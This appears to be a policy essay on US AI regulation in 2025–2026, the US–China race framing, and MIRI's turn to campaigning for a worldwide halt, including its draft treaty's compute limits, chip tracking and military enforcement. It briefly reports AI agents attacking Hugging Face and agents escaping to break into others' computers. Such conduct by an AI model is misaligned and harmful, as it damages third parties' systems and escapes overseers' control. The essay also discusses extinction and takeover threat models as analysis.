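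The number is therefore still in use after the end of the federal order that used it, and New York has adopted it too. Because legislators copy one another, a figure chosen quickly can spread through several laws without anyone defending it again. This could plausibly lock the figure in, but legislators can also choose a different measure. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would cover developers based on how much they invest in AI research and development, according to Obernolte's office.

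SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Its defeat did not discredit its ideas for long. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 US Senate negotiators were drafting a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

### The fight over state laws

The same Senate draft would override state AI laws, which Trump and many Republicans in Congress have wanted since 2025. In May of that year, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Another attempt failed late in the year (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and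 threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the statutes stayed in force.

Obernolte and Trahan's attempt at a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years and replaced them with federal duties. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed and noted that it copied some of its text almost word for word from SB 53. But he thought the override was far too broad and would do more harm than the rest of the bill would do good. Other critics complained that the bill replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

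The sponsors listened to objections for seven weeks and narrowed the override. According to Capitol Releases, the resulting FRONTIER Act won the support of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft. So far the House has only sent it to committee. Rijo (2026) explained in *Democrats win Congress* that the Democratic victory in November's elections then upended Republican plans for an override. Democrats can't easily pass strict federal rules either, because Trump could veto them. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) hoped this would leave light regulation as both parties' only option.

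People who worried about lock-in had regulation in mind, but a law against regulating can also lock in mistaken ideas. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from acting until 2035 on anything they learned about AI. A three-year override is safer because any mistake in it would expire sooner, but it would still matter a great deal if the next three years turned out to be the important ones.

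The government acted even without a federal law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 12 June the administration used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. Bullock wrote that, in practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He was unsure whether the decision was wise, but objected that officials had been caught by surprise, had used powers not designed for AI, and had given the company no due process. Brundage's argument for starting early looks stronger after this episode, since officials who wait for better knowledge may end up improvising.

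### AI as a race with China

The idea that AI is a contest the United States must win, usually against China, has lasted much longer than any of these rules. American officials under three administrations have described AI this way since at least 2019.

Trump's first executive order on AI, in February 2019, aimed to maintain American leadership and protect the technology from strategic competitors. In March 2021 a commission set up by Congress warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Biden's administration put more emphasis on safety, but it also restricted chip sales to China and told national security agencies in October 2024 that the country must lead the world in developing safe AI. Trump's action plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race".

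Trump's order against state laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applied this idea to domestic law. Without naming China, Trump wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and that for it to win, companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

By November 2026, American startups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen" (November 2026). They also wanted the United States to build up its own open models.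 They warned that removing Chinese models later would take years, which is also a fear of lock-in, in this case to software.

Safety advocates almost certainly did not start this competition. In July 2017, China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Dafoe dated the first draft of his AI governance research agenda to the same month, when the field barely existed. The Chinese and American governments also had military and commercial reasons to compete that were unrelated to fears of superintelligence. Companies also found the competition useful as an argument. In March 2025, OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws.

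Some people in the governance turn did strengthen the idea of a race. Matheny, CSET's founding director, also served on the commission that issued the 2021 warning, and CSET's researchers proposed limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China before the government adopted them. They wanted the United States to keep its lead, so they were not provoking a race by accident. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" that simply talking about a race could make countries less willing to cooperate and more willing to neglect safety.

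Trump's order is weak evidence that safety laws strengthened the race framing by giving its supporters something to oppose, because he would probably have wanted much the same order if California had never passed SB 53. The order came soon after SB 53, and in it he accused Biden of trying "to paralyze this industry". But the only state law he named was Colorado's, which concerns discrimination by algorithms. He complained that states had created a patchwork of rules, forced ideological bias into models and interfered with commerce in other states, and none of these complaints was about catastrophic risk.

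The framing of AI as a race between the United States and China has persisted, but that alone doesn't make it lock-in, because the framing may be partly correct. Chinese companies are close behind American ones. It would become lock-in if American officials were so used to thinking that only one country could win that they refused an agreement that both countries could verify and that left both safer. No one has offered them such an agreement, and they have shown some flexibility by talking to China about AI safety in 2026 and by restricting an American model that alarmed them.

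### Which fears have support

Of the predicted ways early action could backfire, the one with the most evidence is that it would burden careful companies most. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's xAI satisfies SB 53 with a framework that gives only a cursory description of its safety practices, while its competitors publish much more. Companies that promise more also take on more legal risk. The June 2026 order also applied only to Anthropic. But the state laws avoid the worse outcome that Alexander and Shah feared, because their thresholds cover any large developer, whatever its leaders believe.

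Yudkowsky's prediction that a frightened public would push governments into racing has much less support. The race began before the public was frightened. According to voter surveys cited in Uuk's newsletter, concern about AI and data centres helped Democrats win Congress. The European Commission hoped the result would make a global agreement easier to reach. After Mythos, the administration gave an intelligence agency a larger role, as Yudkowsky might have expected. But it asked the agency, the NSA, to evaluate companies' models for hacking abilities, not to build an AGI before anyone else.

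Regulation has not done lasting damage to safety advocates' alliances within AI companies. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and two years later it asked California to strengthen SB 53. No one can say how many individual researchers took offence.

The fear that early rules would lock in mistakes has the least support so far, but it also takes the longest to test, because even rules from 2023 are only a few years old. A good test case is the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share, which a California official decided the Hugging Face attack did not meet. Lock-in would mean that in 2030 all three states still use this definition, although regulators and companies agree that it misses AI agents that escape and break into other people's computers, and somebody has written a better one. Legislators would keep rejecting the replacement because companies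 have built their reporting systems around the old wording, or because Congress has copied that wording and forbidden the states to change it. If California corrects the definition in 2027, it will have been an ordinary drafting mistake that lasted about two years.

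## MIRI's move from doubting coordination to campaigning for a halt

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. A colleague later explained, with his and Soares's approval, that the post was serious apart from its title and a final answer offering to treat it all as an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, and that people should try to improve its odds of survival without expecting to succeed. Less than two years later, MIRI was asking the world's governments to stop the development of more capable AI.

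### From "dignity" to a worldwide stop

Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds counted as one bit, so improving them from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 was worth as much as from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. This gave people a reason to keep working on projects that would probably fail. He warned them not to bet everything on a convenient assumption, because people who do this once tend to do it again. Someone who makes five assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.03 percent chance of existing. He wanted people to stay realistic so they could take advantage of any unexpected hope.

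The post contained no plan for governments. Yudkowsky didn't think the problem was mainly political, because he still expected another company to go ahead soon after the leaders held back. He also doubted that fear makes people more careful, but he no longer tried to avoid frightening them. In 2021 he had worried that public alarm might shut down a careful project that could make use of a breakthrough, but now he wrote that "There are no plans left to avoid disrupting".

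On 29 March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky responded in TIME to the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. He hadn't signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to GPT-4, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large computer clusters, track every graphics processor sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he said, governments should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike.

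Two days later he added that he didn't expect governments to adopt the proposal, and wrote, "I expect that we all die." But friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the danger, they often said that perhaps nobody should build AGI. He found this saner than the reactions he had been getting from people in the industry for 20 years, and it gave him what he called a tiny flash of hope.

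### The strategy documents of 2024

MIRI made the change official in a January 2024 strategy update, under a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. It listed three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, public communication in support of that, and research, which would probably get the lowest priority. If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

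One senior colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI was best at research and should work out how regulators could use measurements to set safety standards. She also expected that, over the next one to three years, persuading the people who run AI companies would achieve more than regulation. Her proposal addressed the lack of a safety standard, the obstacle that alignment researchers were best qualified to remove.

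MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024 was blunter, and aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its staff expected ordinary political bargaining to reduce any bill to an ineffective compromise, and thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their children. Several people had advised the staff to be more diplomatic. They replied that many other organisations already were, and that some people at those organisations privately agreed with MIRI but said something weaker in public. MIRI left it to others to organise protests and build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities.

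MIRI had few people to run this campaign at first. Its communications team had two members at the start of 2024. It also set up a technical governance team. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) listed the team's planned work, which included studying the weaknesses of companies' safety frameworks and advising policymakers. Meanwhile, MIRI let go of its Agent Foundations team, which did theoretical alignment research. A reader of a MIRI newsletter (2024) had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the researchers decided that the team would be better off in an organisation that believed in its work.

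By the end of the year, MIRI thought an extinction-scale catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. It had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and didn't know whether the donors who had funded its alignment research would also pay for advocacy. MIRI is therefore unlikely to have changed direction to attract money.

### A book, a treaty and a bigger audience

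In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone. Some critics complained that the book contained almost no empirical research. Its defenders replied that reasoning about a machine nobody has built can still be sound. That is true, but readers still have no independent way to check how likely the conclusion is.

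Two months later, MIRI's technical governance team released a proposed treaty to go with the argument. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote 15 articles with commentary and precedents. They acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty, and suggested smaller steps that could lead up to it, starting with a joint declaration by the United States and China. Despite its low opinion of compromise, MIRI was also willing to praise partial measures. That month the team called a US Senate bill on evaluating AI risks "an exciting step".

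In 2026 MIRI became more like an ordinary campaign. *Announcing* (2026), its June newsletter, introduced a news service about AI, reported a viral TikTok clip of Soares and a Fox News segment with Bourgon, and asked readers to share two graphics. In the autumn, after AI company leaders called for a slower pace, MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky also endorsed a statement by Aaron Scher on MIRI's behalf. An October memo collected Chinese statements since 2017 to show that China was willing to work with other countries on governing AI. The memo helps rebut the claim that China would never talk, but a government can want talks about AI without being willing to stop building it.

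### How much each reason contributed

MIRI (2024) said it changed strategy because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

MIRI lost hope in alignment before it began campaigning for a halt, but that pessimism was not enough to produce the campaign. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI was already reducing its alignment research. Instead of turning to governments then, it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for other plans, supporting some smaller research projects, arguing with other researchers and writing down its views.

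In 2023, people began to listen to warnings about AI, and MIRI hadn't expected so much interest. According to MIRI's January 2024 update, Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to cause a doomsday.

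That was good evidence that governments would discuss the danger, but weak evidence that they would act on it. MIRI seems to have understood this. It still thought its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", and chose it because every other plan looked even worse.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose MIRI thought in 2017 that alignment research had a 10 percent chance of saving humanity and an international agreement had a 0.5 percent chance. By 2024 it might have put alignment research at 0.2 percent and an agreement at 1 percent. An agreement would then be the better plan, mostly because the chance for alignment research had fallen by a factor of 50, while the chance for an agreement had only doubled. The overall outlook would also be much worse.

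Greater hope in governments wouldn't have been enough by itself either. Commenting on the January update, a MIRI staff member wrote that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. The fall in hope for alignment was probably the larger change, and explains why MIRI gave up research as its main activity. The public response explains why it turned to governments, and why in 2023 rather than 2021.

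Another reason for MIRI's shift gets less attention in the strategy documents. While MIRI hoped that a careful company would build a safe AGI, alarming the public could have done harm. By April 2022 Yudkowsky thought there was no such hope left to protect, so raising the alarm risked little. This helps explain why he wrote for *Time* before he had much reason to think governments would listen.

### What the draft agreement would ban

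Members would promise not to develop superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that ability before a system is built. Under the draft, members would therefore assume that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The developer would have to prove otherwise, and officials would not have to show that a particular model is dangerous.

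The limits are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without permission |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed only with prior approval, under monitoring and using approved methods |
| More than 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical AI or self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that existed before the agreement | Banned above 10^23 |

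The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Crossing those thresholds triggers only duties such as testing and disclosure. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the ban's limit. People could keep using these models, but couldn't improve them much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods would make models trained below the limit more capable over time.

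The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which they could later expand. A technical body of specialists would propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. For any training run in the middle range, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and give written approval.

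### Keeping track of chips and researchers

The computing limits are enforceable only if inspectors know where the chips are. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared facility. The owners could keep the chips and use them remotely. The largest cluster allowed to stay undeclared, with 16 H100s, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

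Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because very few companies can make the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A factory that refused monitoring would have to stop making AI chips.

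Because a chip's location doesn't show what it is doing, inspectors would use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared computations to see whether they got the same results. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a large model needs much faster connections than running one does. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

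Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two thirds each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22, and someone with 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week. A limit on computing power would therefore become almost useless within a few years.

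To enforce the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so this would be less daunting than monitoring every programmer. Members would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Research on using AI in fields such as medicine or materials could continue, as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

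### Countries that refuse

Members would not sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside the agreement. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The draft treats this as a last resort, forbids using it to take territory or change a government, and requires the attacker to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop.

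A member country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

The agreement has no expiry date. Members might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had solved difficult problems reliably for years and governments had better safeguards against misuse. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades. In an internal poll in late 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. On that forecast, if making superintelligence safe takes 30 years, as Yudkowsky suggested, governments would have to delay it for about two decades.

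### The obstacles MIRI had named in 2022

The draft corresponds closely to the obstacles that Yudkowsky described in 2022, either in the April post or in his arguments about proliferation.

| Obstacle | Term in the draft | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| If the leaders hold back, another company goes ahead | Every member applies the same ban to everyone in its territory | Secret projects and countries that refuse |
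| AI chips are everywhere | Members declare large clusters and track new chips | Small clusters are hard to find |
| Better methods reduce the computing power needed | Members ban the research and can lower the limits | A few people with ordinary computers could escape notice |
| Nobody can tell which system will be catastrophic | The ban depends on computing power, not on proof of danger | A new kind of AI might need little computing power |
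| More powerful AI makes more money | Members can still sell and use existing AI | Members still have a reason to cheat |
| Restraint only postpones the deadline | The agreement has no expiry date | It has to survive until somebody solves alignment |

The draft deals least well with the last two obstacles. It offers countries access to monitored chips in return for joining, but it can't make a more capable AI less profitable. It also has to survive many changes of government in at least two countries that distrust each other.

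### A reversal or the same analysis

MIRI can reasonably claim that its analysis of what would be necessary has hardly changed. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that stopping a technology completely tends to require everyone to cooperate, which he considered impossible. In 2022 he thought that restraint would only buy time unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. The draft would stop both, and it would use force so that it doesn't need everyone's consent. Yudkowsky wrote in his additions to the *Time* article that the plan wouldn't be viable if every country had to sign voluntarily. A coalition strong enough to compel the rest would change the task from an impossible one to what he had called a majoritarian one, which was very difficult but not impossible.

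In 2024, MIRI acknowledged that it had always known a halt was an option. It wrote that an agreement had been so obviously difficult to get and enforce that, until recently, it had more hope of finding some solution through alignment. On this reading, MIRI was considering the same options as before but had changed its estimate of their chances.

MIRI reversed its view of how people would respond to the danger from AI. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected frightened people to react badly, but MIRI later wrote that the public and policymakers had responded better than it expected. He was also wary then of attracting national security officials, whereas in 2024 MIRI particularly wanted to reach policy advisers with national security experience. In October 2022 Soares treated COVID as evidence that governments would not restrain AI even after a disaster. Three years later, his colleagues on the governance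 team wrote that leaders would find the political will if they understood the danger. They didn't explain why understanding would be enough for AI when, by Soares's account, it hadn't been for dangerous pathogens.

MIRI also changed its estimate of how well governments could control hardware. Yudkowsky had stressed that AI chips were already everywhere, while the governance team stressed how few companies make them. Both points are true, and Yudkowsky had accepted that a concentrated supply would help, but which one is stressed greatly affects whether a treaty seems worth drafting.

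MIRI also found a better answer to Yudkowsky's 2021 question about what a delay would be for. In a footnote to its January 2024 update, MIRI reported that Yudkowsky and Soares thought people shouldn't try to align superintelligence at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to make people smarter first, for example by copying human minds into computers, and have those smarter people work on alignment. A long halt could therefore be valuable even if today's researchers made no progress. The plan depends on technology that nobody has, but it answers much of the earlier argument that delay is pointless without faster alignment research.

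MIRI can be read as having kept its theory of the problem but reversed its predictions about people and its advice on what to do. In 2021, someone following that advice would have tried to help a leading company without alarming the public. By 2024, they would have been warning friends and family and voting with the danger in mind.

### Doubts about whether it could work

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that checking compliance would be difficult, particularly telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. By the draft's estimates, inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. Its drafters are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. But at the speed they assume, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s could exceed the 10^24 limit in about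 four months.

A low limit gives some protection against this. The same 100 chips would need about 32 years to do 10^26 operations, so a small hidden cluster couldn't match a large modern training run unless its owners had much better methods. The plan therefore depends heavily on the research ban, which is the hardest part to check. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape detection, but they think legal bans would greatly hamper those researchers.

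The voting rules would also let the United States or China block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because such inspections require a consensus of the Executive Council. Either country could likewise block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Inspectors would still be at the declared sites, and each country could rely on its spies. But if American intelligence found a secret Chinese project, the United States might have no official remedy except the sanctions and attacks that members can carry out on their own.

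The draft is also somewhat out of date. In 2025 its drafters thought existing models were probably safe to keep running, but warned that governments would need much more invasive controls if developers trained models that could do serious harm in use or automate AI research. OpenAI was running, not training, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An agreement signed now would probably have to restrict what people do with the best existing models, and the drafters weren't sure how well inspectors could monitor that.

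MIRI chose not to propose destroying all AI chips because people would lose the benefits of safe AI, even though destroying the chips would make cheating much slower. It also rejected a short pause in which AI systems would solve alignment. An AI weak enough to trust might not be able to do the work, while one strong enough to do it might not be trustworthy. This is a serious problem for the short pause, but it doesn't make MIRI's own plan more likely to succeed.

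### Airstrikes and nuclear risk

The *Time* article drew more attention for its passage on airstrikes than for anything else. In a forum discussion titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter defended the article as a call for enforceable treaties, and another replied that it went considerably further. Yudkowsky largely agreed with the second commenter, conceding that most treaties bind only their signatories and that an alliance threatening to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent.

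He denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that the allies should be willing to destroy a data centre by conventional means even if the country that owned it threatened nuclear retaliation. He wanted them to announce this in advance, because he thought uncertainty about what countries would fight over had helped start both world wars. He also argued that every law ultimately depends on force, and that people who propose one should admit this.

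Yudkowsky's honesty makes the risks of attacking a data centre easier to judge. If the data centre has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction, and attacking it has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a nuclear war, the attack makes sense only if extinction is at least ten times as bad as nuclear war. Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently powerful AI would almost certainly kill everyone, so the choice is easy for him. But a government that thinks its data centre is harmless would see the attack as unprovoked and might retaliate.

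The draft makes force a last resort and cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, on self-defence. But Article 51 refers to countries that have suffered an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed how far it allows a country to strike first. The draft's other precedents include the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. If Russia is the country that refuses, the most relevant precedent is that nuclear powers have usually avoided attacking each other's territory.

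Scher and colleagues also accept that governments could abuse the power to inspect computers and monitor researchers. They answer that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a far greater danger to freedom. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it, but less so to someone who expects AI to advance slowly and therefore sees no emergency to justify new surveillance.

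### The years spent on research

MIRI began working on alignment around 2003 and didn't make policy a priority until 2023. It defends this by saying that alignment looked more promising for most of that time, and that few people outside the field would have listened before ChatGPT. Both points are plausible. MIRI was also very small, and somebody had to find out whether its technical approach would work.

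But MIRI's own arguments suggest that the delay made a halt harder to achieve. Scher and colleagues warn that an agreement becomes harder to enforce each year as chips spread and methods improve. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020, so a limit of 10^24 agreed that year would not have banned any language model that existed then. By 2025 the same limit would have required the largest AI companies to give up their main line of work. Governments almost certainly wouldn't have agreed to it in 2020, but a few years of preparation might have left them with better ways to monitor chips. Scher and colleagues still expected secure monitoring devices to take another two to five years to develop.

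It is hard to know how actively MIRI discouraged policy work in those years. A commenter on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser recalled Facebook exchanges from around 2016 to 2018 with Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger. In January 2026 the commenter looked up the messages, found that the recollection had some important details wrong, and asked readers to treat it as unreliable.

Other critics thought MIRI had given up on research too early. One reader of the January 2024 update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with the same assumptions. The reader compared them to nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, until Einstein showed that they didn't need it. If alignment is like that, a lack of progress is little evidence of how soon someone might succeed, and campaigning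 on the claim that the problem is hopeless could discourage a talented person who would have solved it.

Another reader worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment appeared to make progress, even if the progress was an illusion. The staff member who answered agreed with a third reader that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less on other subjects if it turns out to be wrong about alignment.
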